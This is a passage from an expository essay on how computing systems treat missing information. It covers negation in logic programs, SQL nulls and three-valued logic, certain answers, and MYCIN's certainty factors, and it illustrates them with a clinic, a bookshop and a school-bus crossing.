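| Prolog's search | none, because the search never ends |
| Well-founded semantics | undefined |
| True in at least one stable model | no |
| True in every stable model | yes, because there are no models in which it could be false |

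Each answer is correct under its own reading, so someone who gets a "yes" or "no" from such a program cannot interpret it without knowing the reading. In Bao and colleagues' main test, the language models Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly once the prompt named the reading, but the open-weight models made many mistakes.

If the well-founded semantics leaves nothing undefined, its result is also the only stable model. It leaves nothing undefined in the clinic's program, and neither semantics helps Ben. His allergy has no entry and no rule, so both make it false, and he still gets amoxicillin. A fact becomes undefined only when it depends on a circle of rules with "not" in it, so a missing record alone doesn't make a fact undefined.

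### "No known train" and "known to be no train"

"Not" has a deeper ambiguity that remains even when every semantics gives the same result. Denecker and colleagues imagine a man whom an earthquake has separated from his family, and a program with the single rule "unhappy if not safe". Every standard semantics makes "unhappy" true, but the same program and output can be read in two ways. If "not" means that the man does not know whether his family is safe, he is unhappy because he is uncertain. If the program is read as a complete set of definitions, nothing in it makes the family safe, so they are not safe, and he is unhappy for that reason.

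Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, gave programmers a way to distinguish failing to find a fact from establishing that it is false. They considered ordinary logic programs' inability to deal directly with incomplete information an important limitation. Their extended programs keep "not P" for a failed search for P and add explicit negation, written ¬P, which holds only if the program states it or derives it from a rule.

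The standard illustration is a school bus at a railway crossing. Schweimeier and Schroeder, in *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming*, credit it to John McCarthy and trace its first publication to a 1990 paper by Gelfond and Lifschitz. The bus may cross if no train is approaching, which a programmer could write in two ways:

```
cross  if  not train
cross  if  ¬train
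```

| What the program can prove | "cross if not train" | "cross if ¬train" |
|---|---|---|
| A train is approaching | does not permit crossing | does not permit crossing |
| No train is approaching | permits crossing | permits crossing |
| Neither | permits crossing | does not permit crossing |

The rules differ only in the last row, when something blocks the driver's view or a sensor has stopped sending signals. In that case, "cross if not train" sends the bus onto the tracks because information is missing. In a language where "not" always means a failed search, the programmer cannot write the safer rule directly. Gelfond and Lifschitz show that a simple preprocessor can work around this by removing explicit negation from a program, in effect giving "no train" its own relation name. The programmer still has to recognize that failing to find a train and knowing there is no train are separate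 conditions.

With both negations, a program can also act on its own ignorance. *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)* (2014) gives the driver three rules, to cross if ¬train, to wait if train, and to listen if neither is provable. After a train has passed, the program should delete "train" without adding "¬train", because a second train may be coming and the driver ought to listen again. The clinic can treat its patients in the same way:

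```
amoxicillin(x)  if  infected(x) and ¬allergic(x)
other_drug(x)   if  infected(x) and allergic(x)
ask(x)          if  infected(x) and not allergic(x) and not ¬allergic(x)
```

Ana gets another drug, as before. The program can prove neither allergic(Ben) nor ¬allergic(Ben), so it concludes that someone should ask Ben. If tests later rule out the allergy and a clinician enters ¬allergic(Ben), he gets amoxicillin.

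The "ask" rule detects that an answer is missing but does not identify the reason. Denecker and colleagues retell Gelfond and Lifschitz's example of a school that awards scholarships based on grades and minority status and interviews every candidate whose eligibility it cannot determine. Brit belongs to a minority, but the school does not have her grades. David has fair grades and does not belong to a minority, a combination the policy does not cover. The program selects both for an interview, which may supply Brit's grades but not the missing rule.

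Explicit negation also takes more work to maintain. Someone has to enter or derive the negative facts, which the closed-world assumption was meant to make unnecessary, and a program may now prove both P and ¬P. Rules that combine the two negations can derive some of the negative facts. Schweimeier and Schroeder let the bus driver conclude ¬train from "not train", but only if the driver is wearing glasses. Under that rule, a driver's failure to see a train counts as evidence that there is none only if the driver would have seen one.

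## The view that gaps should be marked: nulls and three-valued logic

The clinic's table of reactions has columns for patient, date and substance, but nobody knows which substance caused Ben's reaction on May 3. If the clerk omits the row, a query under the closed-world assumption will show that Ben had no reaction that day. If the clerk enters "none" as the substance, a program will eventually treat "none" as the name of a drug. The clerk can instead record the patient and date and put a null, a marker for a missing value, in the substance column.

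Codd took up nulls when he extended his relational model in 1979. He wanted a marker that differs from every ordinary value and works the same way in every column. Without one, each programmer picks their own code for "missing", such as -1 or 999, and anyone who averages the column has to know that code to exclude it.

A null can only mark a gap in a row that exists. If nobody creates a row for Ben's reaction, there is no cell to leave blank, and the query still returns a result as if the reaction never happened. Nulls therefore help only with gaps that somebody noticed.

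### What a blank can mean

In his lecture slides *Incomplete Information*, the database theorist Leonid Libkin lists three things a null could mean: a value exists but is unknown, no value exists, or there is no information at all. Suppose the clinic has a column for the date of each patient's last dose of penicillin. Ben has taken penicillin but can't remember when. Dan has never taken it, so there is no date to enter. Nobody has asked Carla. SQL uses the same NULL for all three.

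The difference affects the answers. If a doctor asks who last took penicillin before 2020, "unknown" is right for Ben and Carla, but the answer for Dan should be "no". Theorists have mostly avoided the problem by choosing one meaning for null. Imieliński and Lipski (1984), for example, define it as a currently unknown value in a column that applies.

Codd later proposed splitting the marker in two, one for each case named in the title of his 1986 SIGMOD Record paper, *Missing information (applicable and inapplicable) in relational databases*. According to Darwen's *How To Handle Missing Information Without Using NULL* (2012), Codd called them A-marks and I-marks and paired them with a four-valued logic. Ben's cell would get an A-mark and Dan's an I-mark. Carla's fits neither, because the clinic doesn't know whether a date exists.

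*The Meaning of Null in Databases and Programming Languages* reports that nobody implemented the proposal, largely because it would have made the language much more complex. It also argues that two markers would not have removed the inconsistencies of null, and that nulls arise for far more than two reasons. HL7's list of reasons for missing data supports that last point. But HL7 also shows that a system can record the reason without adding a truth value for each one, by attaching an ordinary code to the missing entry.

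Gottlob and Zicari added a different kind of null, called "open". Inserting it makes the system read a column, part of a table or a whole table under the open-world assumption. That would cover Carla as well as rows that nobody has created yet.

### How SQL computes with "unknown"

Once a cell can be blank, some comparisons have no definite result. In SQL, comparing a missing substance with penicillin gives "unknown", a third truth value beside true and false. "Null = null" is also unknown, since two blanks may stand for different values. To find the blanks, a programmer has to use a special test, IS NULL, which is always true or false.

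SQL then combines truth values by a fixed table, in which the order of p and q makes no difference:

| p | q | p AND q | p OR q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | false | false | false |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| false | unknown | false | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

NOT swaps true and false and leaves unknown unchanged. If we write false as 0, unknown as ½ and true as 1, then AND takes the smaller number, OR takes the larger, and NOT subtracts the number from 1. Logicians call this system Kleene's three-valued logic. Modern SQL's guide *The Three-Valued Logic of SQL* recommends thinking of each null as "could be anything". On that reading, "false AND unknown" is false because no value of the null could make it true.

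The logic has three values, but a query can only return a row or leave it out. SQL returns a row only if the query's condition is true for it, so it leaves out rows where the condition is unknown along with those where it is false. If a doctor asks who reacted to penicillin, the result omits Ben, just as it would if he had reacted to latex, and the doctor doesn't see the gap that the clerk correctly recorded.

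The opposite question is more dangerous:

```
SELECT name FROM Patients
WHERE name NOT IN
  (SELECT patient FROM Reactions
   WHERE substance = 'penicillin')
```

The inner query lists the patients who reacted to penicillin, and it drops Ben because its condition evaluates to unknown for him. Ben is not on that list, so the outer query returns him among the patients with no penicillin reaction, which is over-closure even though the system has a marker for unknown.

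A careful programmer can prevent it. If the inner condition reads "(substance = 'penicillin') IS NOT FALSE", the inner query keeps Ben as a possible reactor, so the outer query leaves him out. According to Modern SQL, some current databases lack this test, though a longer expression has the same effect in practically all of them. Either way, the programmer has to remember to include it in each query.

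Other parts of SQL treat nulls differently. A CHECK constraint, which rejects bad entries, accepts a row unless the condition is false, so a rule that no daily dose may exceed 4,000 mg will accept a row whose dose is missing. Adding a null to a number gives a null, but adding up a column skips the nulls. In one of Libkin's examples, a column that holds 1 and a null has a total of 1. When SQL groups rows, it treats all nulls as equal.

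### One missing order number

Guagliardo and Libkin, in *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls*, use a small bookshop to show how much damage one blank can do. The shop has three orders, Ord1, Ord2 and Ord3, and two payments. Customer Cust1 paid for Ord1 and customer Cust2 paid for Ord2. This query looks for unpaid orders:

```
SELECT order_id FROM Orders
WHERE order_id NOT IN
  (SELECT order_id FROM Payments)
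```

It returns Ord3, as it should. Now suppose the order number in Cust2's payment is missing. The list of paid orders becomes {Ord1, null}, and SQL evaluates the three orders as follows:

```
Ord1:  NOT (Ord1 = Ord1 OR Ord1 = null) = NOT (true OR unknown)  = false
Ord2:  NOT (Ord2 = Ord1 OR Ord2 = null) = NOT (false OR unknown) = unknown
Ord3:  NOT (Ord3 = Ord1 OR Ord3 = null) = NOT (false OR unknown) = unknown
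```

No condition is true, so the result is empty. Yet two payments cannot cover three orders, so at least one order must be unpaid. With 1,000 orders and the same two payments, the query would still return nothing, although at least 998 orders would be unpaid.

The empty result is defensible. These records don't show whether Ord2 or Ord3 is unpaid, so the system can't safely list any order. But a manager will read an empty list as "everything is paid".

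Libkin's slides include a missile-defense version of the same query. A database lists three incoming missiles and two active interceptors, one of which has no recorded target. A query for missiles that no interceptor is targeting returns nothing, although there must be at least one.

The result also depends on how the programmer writes the query. A common alternative uses NOT EXISTS instead of NOT IN to find orders with no matching payment. A more roundabout query selects the orders that are not among the unpaid ones, which should give the paid orders.

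| Query | All order numbers known | One order number missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid orders, with NOT IN | Ord3 | none |
| Unpaid orders, with NOT EXISTS | Ord3 | Ord2, Ord3 |
| Orders not among the unpaid ones, with NOT IN twice | Ord1, Ord2 | Ord1, Ord2, Ord3 |

In the second query, SQL looks for payments that match Ord2. The comparison with the null is unknown, so SQL drops that payment, finds no match and lists Ord2 as unpaid. The third query gives a worse result. It lists all three orders as paid, because its inner part returns the empty list from the first query and no order is on that list. This cannot be right whatever the missing number is, because there are only two payments on file.

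### Why "x = 5 or x is not 5" comes out unknown

If x is null, SQL evaluates both "x = 5" and "x is not 5" as unknown, so it also evaluates "x = 5 or x is not 5" as unknown, even though that is true of any number. In the bookshop, a query for customers whose payment was for Ord2 or for some other order therefore returns only Cust1. It omits Cust2, whose payment has a null order, although that payment must also have been for one or the other.

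This happens because SQL's logic is truth-functional, which means it computes the truth value of a compound statement only from the truth values of its parts. When SQL evaluates the OR, it has two unknowns and no record that they came from the same blank.

Changing the truth table would not help. The statement "x = 5 or y = 5", where x and y are separate blanks, is also "unknown OR unknown", but it is false if both numbers are 7. If the table gave "true" for two unknowns, the result would be right for the first statement and wrong for this one. A truth-functional method has to give both statements the same value, and only "unknown" is never a mistake. The drawback is a form of under-closure, but evaluation is fast because SQL only has to look up a few truth-table entries for each row.

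Reiter (1983) thought that attempts to define such tables typically fail because they are based on the wrong idea of a database. In that view, a database is a picture of the world in which every statement has a truth value, so missing information requires a third value. Reiter preferred to treat a database as a set of statements from which answers follow by proof. A blank then becomes an "or" statement, like the note about Carla's rash. "x = 5 or x is not 5" follows from any set of statements because it is a law of logic.

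### Answers that hold however the blanks are filled

To say that SQL's answers are wrong, we need a definition of the right ones. Since the late 1970s, theorists have defined a correct answer as one that holds however the missing values are filled in. They call it a certain answer.

Let D be a database with nulls. A valuation v replaces every null in D with an ordinary value, and v(D) is the completed database. If Q is a query, then Q(v(D)) is the set of rows that it returns from that completion, and

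```
certain(Q, D) = { t : t is in Q(v(D)) for every valuation v }
```

The definition fills in blanks but never adds rows, so it keeps the closed-world assumption for everything except the blanks themselves. For the unpaid orders there are four cases:

| Missing order number | Unpaid orders |
|---|---|
| Ord1 | Ord2, Ord3 |
| Ord2 | Ord3 |
| Ord3 | Ord2 |
| anything else | Ord2, Ord3 |

No order appears in every line, so "Which orders are unpaid?" has no certain answers. Guagliardo and Libkin point out that SQL's empty result for the NOT IN query is correct by this standard. But every line contains at least one order, so the certain answer to "Is any order unpaid?" is yes. A program that checks whether the NOT IN query returns any rows will wrongly conclude that no order is unpaid. The NOT EXISTS query returns Ord2 and Ord3, but neither is a certain answer, since either one may be paid.

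The definition also needs a small change to handle rows with nulls. If a doctor asks for the whole table of reactions, the definition leaves Ben out, because no single version of his completed row appears in every completion. Libkin (2015), in *SQL's Three-Valued Logic and Certain Answers*, therefore lets t contain nulls and requires v(t), the row with its blanks filled in, to be in Q(v(D)) for every completion. Ben's row, including its blank, then counts as certain.

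Checking every completion quickly becomes impractical, since twenty blanks with ten candidate values each give 10^20 completions. A cleverer method might avoid checking them all, but Libkin shows that a fast general method would also solve a famous hard problem, which is to color the points of a network with three colors so that no line joins two points of the same color.

A database can represent a network by giving each point its own null and storing, for each line, a row with the nulls of its two ends. Filling in the nulls then assigns each point a color. Suppose a query asks whether some row contains the same value twice or at least four different values occur. The answer is yes in every completion exactly when three colors are not enough to give the two ends of every line different colors. No known algorithm solves this coloring problem in polynomial time, and one exists only if P =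 NP. If completions may also add new rows, as under the open-world assumption, no algorithm can compute the certain answers to every SQL-style query.

SQL uses so little computation to evaluate a query that it provably cannot return all the certain answers and nothing else. Its wrong answers come from negation, as Prolog's do. If a query contains no negation, every answer SQL returns is certain. This covers a large class of queries, such as one for customers who have paid for a listed order.

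### An evaluation that returns only correct answers

Computing exact answers takes too much computation, so a system has to make some errors, but its designers can choose which kind. Libkin's method returns only certain answers, but it may miss some of them.

The method starts from an explanation of SQL's worst results. SQL uses three values (true, false and unknown) while it checks a condition, but an inner query returns only the rows that came out true. The outer query therefore can't distinguish unknown from false, and a "not" there turns both into true. This put Ben on the list of patients with no penicillin reaction and made three orders come out as paid.

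Libkin uses all three truth values throughout the query. The claim that a row is in a table is true if the table lists the row, false if no way of filling in the nulls would make the row match a listed one, and unknown otherwise. In the bookshop, the claim that Cust1 paid for Ord2 is false, because Cust1's only payment was for Ord1. The claim that Cust2 paid for Ord2 is unknown, because the null in Cust2's payment could stand for Ord2. Libkin also labels each null, so that a null that appears twice equals itself.

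With these rules, the roundabout query for paid orders returns only Ord1, which is the only certain answer. Ord1 is certainly paid, while for Ord2 and Ord3, "paid", "not paid" and "not unpaid" are all unknown. Libkin proves that the method is safe for every query in relational calculus, the logical core of SQL. A row it labels true is a certain answer and a row it labels false is certainly not an answer, but a label of unknown guarantees neither.

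The method still combines truth values with truth tables, so it finds "x = 5 or x is not 5" unknown when x is null. In a table with two rows, (b, 1) and (b, 2), where b is the same missing value in both, at least one row must hold two different values, because b cannot equal both 1 and 2. The method misses this certain answer too, because it checks each comparison separately and finds both unknown.

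Libkin's first version for actual databases was efficient in theory but unusable in practice, because some queries ran out of memory on tables with fewer than 1,000 rows. Guagliardo and Libkin replaced it with a pair of queries, one that returns only certain answers and one whose results include every possible answer. For the unpaid orders, the first query returns nothing and the second returns Ord2 and Ord3, so the manager can see that no order is certainly unpaid but those two might be. The change mostly consists of turning comparisons inside a NOT EXISTS into "equal, or one of them is null".

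They tested the first query of the pair on PostgreSQL with a standard business benchmark in which they had blanked out values at random. All the queries they tried in ordinary SQL returned some false answers, even when only 0.5% of the values that could be missing were missing, and in extreme cases nearly all the answers were false. The price of avoiding them varied:

- About half of the rewritten queries ran less than 4% slower than the originals.
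- Some ran more than 1,000 times faster, because they could establish early that no correct answer existed, while the original kept searching for wrong ones.
- Others ran at half the original speed on a 1 GB database and a quarter of it at 10 GB.

In their tests, the rewritten queries missed none of the certain answers that SQL had found. But Console, Guagliardo and colleagues (2020) report in a later comparison, *Coping with Incomplete Data*, that the share of correct answers returned fell quickly as more data went missing.

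Guagliardo and Libkin chose to avoid false answers because they consider a wrong answer worse than a missing one, though they grant that others may disagree. At the clinic, which error is worse depends on the question. A wrong name could kill someone if the list is of patients who can safely take penicillin, and so could a missing name if the list is of patients to warn about it. The second of the two queries is meant for cases like the warning list.

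Requiring certain answers can also seem too strict. If one table contains the number 1 and another contains a single blank, then 1 is in the first table but not the second unless the blank happens to be 1. That one possibility keeps 1 from being a certain answer. Console and colleagues describe a related result. If the missing values are drawn at random from a larger and larger set, the probability that a given row is an answer approaches either 0 or 1. The rows whose probability approaches 1 are exactly those the system finds by treating each null as a new value unlike any other, and it can do this quickly.

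For the unpaid orders, this method returns both Ord2 and Ord3, since an order number drawn from a huge set is almost never either of them. But a shop's payments are for its own orders. If we require this and treat the three orders as equally likely, Ord2 and Ord3 each have a ⅔ probability of being unpaid. These probabilities depend on what else the shop knows, and both drop to ½ if it knows that nobody pays for the same order twice.

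### Codd, Date and two-valued SQL

Chris Date, who wrote widely used books on relational databases, wanted to get rid of nulls. Console and colleagues quote his verdict that "you can never trust the answers you get from a database with nulls." The examples above support this for SQL, at least when a query contains a "not". Hugh Darwen, Date's frequent co-author, calls SQL's null a disaster and says supporters of the relational model split over it, with Codd proposing more markers while Date and Darwen wanted none.

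Date objects to nulls partly on principle. Codd defined a relation as a set of lists of values, and a null is not a value, so a table with nulls is not a relation. O'Reilly's *A Relational Approach to Missing Information*, an appendix to one of Date's books, describes an alternative that uses ordinary two-valued logic, stores only relations, and can handle any number of kinds of missing information.

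One way to avoid nulls is to split tables until no cell can be blank. The clinic could keep one table of reactions with patient and date, a second that gives the substance where it is known, and a third that lists reactions whose substance is unknown. Ben's reaction would be in the first and third. The third table explicitly records what the clinic does not know, and a fourth could list the reactions that nobody has investigated. But the doctor's query must still search the right tables. If a programmer searches only the table of known substances for people who reacted to penicillin, Ben is missing from the result, and the system clears him just as SQL did.

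The dispute treats null markers and a third truth value as one issue, but a database can have the markers without the truth value. *SQL Nulls and Two-Valued Logic* (Libkin and Peterfreund, 2023) proposes a version of SQL that keeps nulls but makes any comparison with a null false instead of unknown. SQL already treats unknown as false when it decides which rows to keep, and the proposal applies that rule earlier, to each comparison.

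They prove that the change leaves SQL's expressive power the same. Every query in ordinary SQL has a two-valued equivalent that returns the same rows from every database, and the reverse also holds. The translation adds tests for null where needed and makes the query longer by at most a constant factor, so existing databases can run two-valued queries. On data without nulls, every query gives the same result as before. The proof covers totals, grouping and recursive queries as well as the basic language.

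The switch would change few well-written queries. Of 121 queries in two standard benchmarks, 120 give the same results under both logics, mainly because the columns they use under a "not" can never be null. Experienced programmers wrote those queries, though, and they know how to avoid the traps.

Libkin and Peterfreund also asked users which behavior they preferred. Of the 57 who replied, 81% worked with databases and 19% were academics. Where the two logics return different rows, they preferred the two-valued result by about three to one. They also favored two-valued logic, by 60% to 40%, on whether two queries ought to be equivalent. On a rule about references between tables, they split almost evenly between two values, three values and "do not know". Libkin and Peterfreund call the survey preliminary, and it measures what people expect a query to return, though their expectations may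 not be correct.

Console and colleagues partly defend SQL's designers. They start with six states of knowledge about a claim, from "true in every possible world" to "no information", and work out how these should combine. Database software speeds up queries by rearranging their conditions, which relies on laws such as "p and p" being the same as p. The largest part of the six-valued system that obeys the necessary laws is the three-valued logic SQL already has. SQL's truth tables are therefore a good choice if a database is to have a truth value for ignorance. They attribute the wrong answers to mixing two- and three-valued logic within one query.

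Two-valued SQL removes that mixture, but it does not make the answers certain. It treats "Ord2 = null" as false, so even the NOT IN query for unpaid orders lists Ord2 and Ord3. All the usual ways of writing the query now give the same result, and programmers can predict it. But one of the two customers may receive a reminder for a book they have already paid for, because two-valued SQL again treats a missing fact as a "no", this time inside a row. Libkin and Peterfreund treat correctness as a separate problem, to be solved by adapting methods like Libkin's to two-valued logic.

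## The view that ignorance is a matter of degree: certainty factors

SQL returns the same "unknown" for a patient nobody has asked about allergies and for one whose rash almost certainly came from penicillin, though doctors would treat the two differently. Few findings in infectious disease are conclusive, so a system that only marks what is unknown would lose most of what a specialist knows. MYCIN's designers gave every conclusion a certainty factor, a number for the strength of the evidence behind it. Heckerman writes in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article mostly about the method's flaws, that certainty factors became the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based systems.

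### Why MYCIN did not use probability

Shortliffe described MYCIN in his 1975 Stanford dissertation, which became the book *Computer-Based Medical Consultations* (1976). The program decided which organisms were causing significant disease, worked out what they probably were, listed the drugs that might work and picked the best. The 1975 version had 200 rules about blood infections. By 1978 the program had almost 500 rules, and most of the new ones dealt with meningitis.

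The physicians who supplied the rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), reports that the team first planned to turn these into probabilities and combine them with Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. For each organism, the theorem requires the organism's frequency and the probability of each pattern of findings in patients who have it. Twenty yes-or-no findings can form more than a million patterns, and hospitals had no such figures. Many medical programs of the time reduced the number of estimates by assuming that findings are independent of each other, but, as Adams wrote in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, most realistic problems still need more estimates than anyone can manage.

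The specialists raised a different objection. In one of MYCIN's rules, an organism that keeps the violet Gram stain, is round and grows in chains is a streptococcus with a strength of 0.7. If 0.7 is a probability, the probability of "not a streptococcus" must be 0.3. Shortliffe and Buchanan reported in 1975 that an expert would accept the 0.7 but deny that the same findings supported "not a streptococcus" to degree 0.3, because all three findings favor streptococcus.

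Probability theory can accommodate the expert's judgment, however. If streptococci cause a tenth of such infections, the findings raise the probability of streptococcus from 0.1 to 0.7 and lower the probability of "anything else" from 0.9 to 0.3. The 0.3 is down from 0.9, so it isn't evidence against streptococcus. The expert was thinking about how much the findings change belief, while a probability measures the resulting belief. Shortliffe and Buchanan based their measure on the change.

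### How the factor measures a change in belief

Let P(h) be the probability of a hypothesis h before the evidence e, and P(h|e) its probability afterward. The original definitions are:

```
MB = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))    if e raises the probability of h, otherwise 0
MD = (P(h) − P(h|e)) / P(h)          if e lowers the probability of h, otherwise 0
CF = MB − MD
```

MB, the measure of belief, is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. MD, the measure of disbelief, is the share of the earlier belief that the evidence removes. CF, the certainty factor, runs from -1 (disproved) to 1 (proved). For the streptococcus, MB is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. For "not a streptococcus", MD is also 0.6/0.9, so its certainty factor is -0.67. Findings that favor a hypothesis therefore count equally against its negation, as the expert wanted.

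Experts rarely worked from these formulas. They took a few factors from published statistics, such as those relating a patient's age to the cause of meningitis, and estimated most of the others directly. Their estimates cluster around 0.8 and 0.2. They also reflect more than evidence. MYCIN's rule for burned patients gives extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because that organism often kills and resists most common antibiotics. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* concedes that a factor of 0.2 could mean either that a finding raises the probability by a fairly precise 20% or that the expert was only 20% sure of any connection, and the number alone does not distinguish the two.

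### Three pieces of evidence about one organism

Suppose the laboratory grows an organism from Ben's blood, and it is certain that the organism has the stain, shape and chains described above. An invented rule with a factor of 0.5 also points to streptococcus, based on two findings from an earlier culture with factors of 0.9 and 0.8. Under another invented rule, with a factor of -0.3, the site of the infection is evidence against streptococcus.

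For conditions joined by "and", MYCIN takes the smallest factor among them, and it multiplies the result by the factor of the rule:

```
stain, shape, chains:    0.7 × min(1, 1, 1)   =  0.7
earlier culture:         0.5 × min(0.9, 0.8)  =  0.4
site of infection:      −0.3 × 1              = −0.3
```

It then combines the results two at a time. If x and y are two factors for the same hypothesis, the later version of the formula is:

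```
both positive:    x + y(1 − x)
both negative:    x + y(1 + x)
opposite signs:   (x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|))
```

The two positive results give 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82, because the earlier culture removes 40% of the doubt that the stain, shape and chains left. Adding the evidence from the site gives (0.82 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.74, and combining the three results in any other order gives the same value.

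MYCIN uses a rule only if each condition has a certainty factor above 0.2. If one of the findings from the earlier culture stood at 0.2, the whole rule would fail. The team added this threshold because MYCIN would otherwise have pursued weakly supported hypotheses and asked the physician more questions, with little effect on the conclusion.

MYCIN originally combined all the evidence for a hypothesis into MB and the evidence against it into MD, then subtracted MD from MB. This let one negative rule overwhelm any number of positive ones. Eight or nine rules with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 bring MB to about 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 then reduces the result to 0.199, just under the threshold. Around 1977 Bill van Melle, a member of the team, introduced the division in the last line of the formula, which changes 0.199 to 0.199/0.2, or more than 0.99. The old method would have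 given 0.52 for Ben.

The revision did not fix another weakness, that many small factors add up to near certainty. For example, 22 rules with factors of 0.1 each bring a hypothesis to 0.9. The result also depends on how an expert divides the evidence into rules. If any one of three findings supports a diagnosis with strength 0.5 and all three are present, a single rule joining them with "or" gives 0.5, because MYCIN takes the largest factor for "or", while three separate rules give 0.875.

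Certainty factors are also truth-functional, like SQL's truth values. "The organism is a streptococcus or it is not" must be true, but MYCIN's rule for "or" gives it 0.74, the larger of 0.74 and -0.74. With no evidence, the statement would get 0.

### What MYCIN did with "unknown"

*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session about a real Stanford patient, a 34-year-old man with suspected meningitis, whose treatment did not depend on the program. The physician entered "unknown" four times, including for the patient's blood glucose level and for signs of damage to a particular part of the brain. MYCIN continued each time. It found four bacteria worth treating and recommended ampicillin with gentamicin.

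For a laboratory result, MYCIN asked the physician first and tried to infer the value from its rules if the physician did not know. For a judgment, such as whether an organism was a contaminant, it tried its rules first and asked only if no rule could supply the value. Physicians could also give partial answers. In Shortliffe's example, the program asks whether an organism grew in clumps, chains or pairs, and the user enters 6 for clumps, 3 for chains and -8 for pairs on a scale from -10 to 10. Without this option, the user might have typed "unknown", which would have given the program no information about how the organism grew.

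Programmers could write rules that tested the state of the evidence. KNOWN was true of an attribute such as an organism's identity if its best-supported value had a factor above 0.2, and NOTKNOWN was true otherwise. Other tests looked at one particular value. Applied to Ben's penicillin allergy, they resemble the two kinds of negation in logic programs:

| MYCIN's test | Factor for "Ben is allergic" | Nearest equivalent in a logic program |
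|---|---|---|
| SAME | above 0.2 | allergic |
| THOUGHTNOT | below -0.2 | ¬allergic |
| NOTSAME | 0.2 or below | not allergic |
| MIGHTBE | -0.2 or above | not ¬allergic |
| VNOTKNOWN | from -0.2 to 0.2 | neither provable |

A value with no evidence has a certainty factor of 0. NOTSAME is therefore true of an allergy that nobody has asked the patient about, just as "not" succeeds in Prolog when a search fails, while THOUGHTNOT requires evidence against the allergy. A programmer who confused the two could treat missing evidence of an allergy as evidence that the patient has none, like the bus driver who crosses the railway because he has no information about a train.

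These tests turn a scale of degrees back into a few categories, and in 1976 the team argued about where the lines should go. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, gave many of them factors of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15 because he thought clinicians add up small clues until they have enough to act. One or two clues of 0.1 leave a value "not known" (two combine to 0.19), but three make it "known" (0.27). William Clancey, a teammate, wrote of the threshold: "Above that point I know something; below it I know nothing." He could not see how something too weak to make a value known could still count as evidence. He later accepted small factors on condition that the rules were independent, which proved harder to satisfy.

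### Adams's two hypotheses

In 1976, J. Barclay Adams of Massachusetts General Hospital showed that much of the model follows from ordinary probability theory if the pieces of evidence are independent, both among all patients and among those with the disease. Shortliffe and Buchanan's combining formula therefore still relied implicitly on the independence assumption.

The assumption also limits the numbers experts can choose. Suppose one patient in eleven has a disease, and one finding supports it with an MB of 0.7. By the definition of MB, this finding multiplies the disease's probability by 8. A second, independent finding with an MB of 0.4 multiplies it by 5, so the two together give a "probability" of 8 × 5/11, or about 3.6. To keep the result at or below 1, the second MB would have to be under 0.04. An expert who fills in factors rule by rule has no way to notice the conflict.

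Adams's best-known objection concerns ranking. MYCIN used the factors to decide which hypotheses to act on, but a factor measures a change in belief. Take two hypotheses that the same evidence supports:

| | Probability before | Probability after | Certainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 |

MYCIN would rank B first, although A is more probable. The problem disappears if all the hypotheses start out equally likely. The developers replied that for the identity of an organism, MYCIN's main diagnostic question, every candidate starts with a small probability, so its certainty factor is close to its final probability. But they admitted that MYCIN used the same model for yes-or-no questions, where one of the answers must start at 0.5 or more.

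### Heckerman's likelihood ratios

In 1985 David Heckerman, then at Stanford, showed that the original definition of certainty factors is inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used to combine them. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) keeps the formulas and changes the definition. The new one uses the likelihood ratio λ, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

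```
λ = P(e|h) / P(e|not h)

CF = 1 − 1/λ    if λ is 1 or more
CF = λ − 1      if λ is less than 1
```

By Bayes' theorem, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by its likelihood ratio, λ. Ben's factors of 0.7, 0.4 and -0.3 correspond to ratios of 3.33, 1.67 and 0.7. Their product is 3.89, and 1 − 1/3.89 is 0.74, the same as MYCIN's result. The revised formula for combining rules, which van Melle had introduced to fix a practical fault, matches Bayes' theorem exactly.

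Under this reading, the 0.74 alone doesn't determine how probable streptococcus is. Evidence of that strength raises the probability to about 80% if half of all such infections are streptococcal, but only to about 4% if one in a hundred is. A physician who reads 0.74 as "probably streptococcus" would therefore be right in one hospital and badly wrong in another. Adams's ranking problem also remains, because his two hypotheses get factors of 0.56 and 0.94 under the new definition.

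The match with Bayes' theorem holds only if the pieces of evidence are independent among cases where the hypothesis is true and also among cases where it is false. Heckerman considers this a stronger assumption than the one in older medical programs, which assumed independence within each competing diagnosis. His example is identifying the type of an unknown aircraft from clues such as its speed and the size of its fuselage. The clues may well be independent among aircraft of a single type. But "not a fighter" covers airliners, transports and bombers, and in that mixture, a clue that suggests an airliner makes the other features of an airliner more likely. With more than two possible diagnoses, the condition is practically impossible to meet.

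MYCIN's formula for combining certainty factors can count the same evidence several times. If radio, television and newspapers all report thousands of deaths from the Chernobyl accident, the formula combines the three reports into near certainty, even if they all come from the same telephone interview and should count as one.

Evidence can interact in other ways. Clancey tried out three rules for predicting rain: a forecast with a 20% chance of rain (0.1), many clouds (0.1) and summer (-0.9). Together, the formula of the time gave them -0.71, although he would have said 0.5. Clouds and a forecast of possible rain are much stronger evidence of rain in a dry Californian summer than in winter, so no fixed number for "many clouds" can be right in both seasons.

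In the abstract of his 1985 paper, Heckerman adds that the rules must form a tree, and concludes that these assumptions are rarely true in practice.

### The defense: choosing a drug tolerates errors

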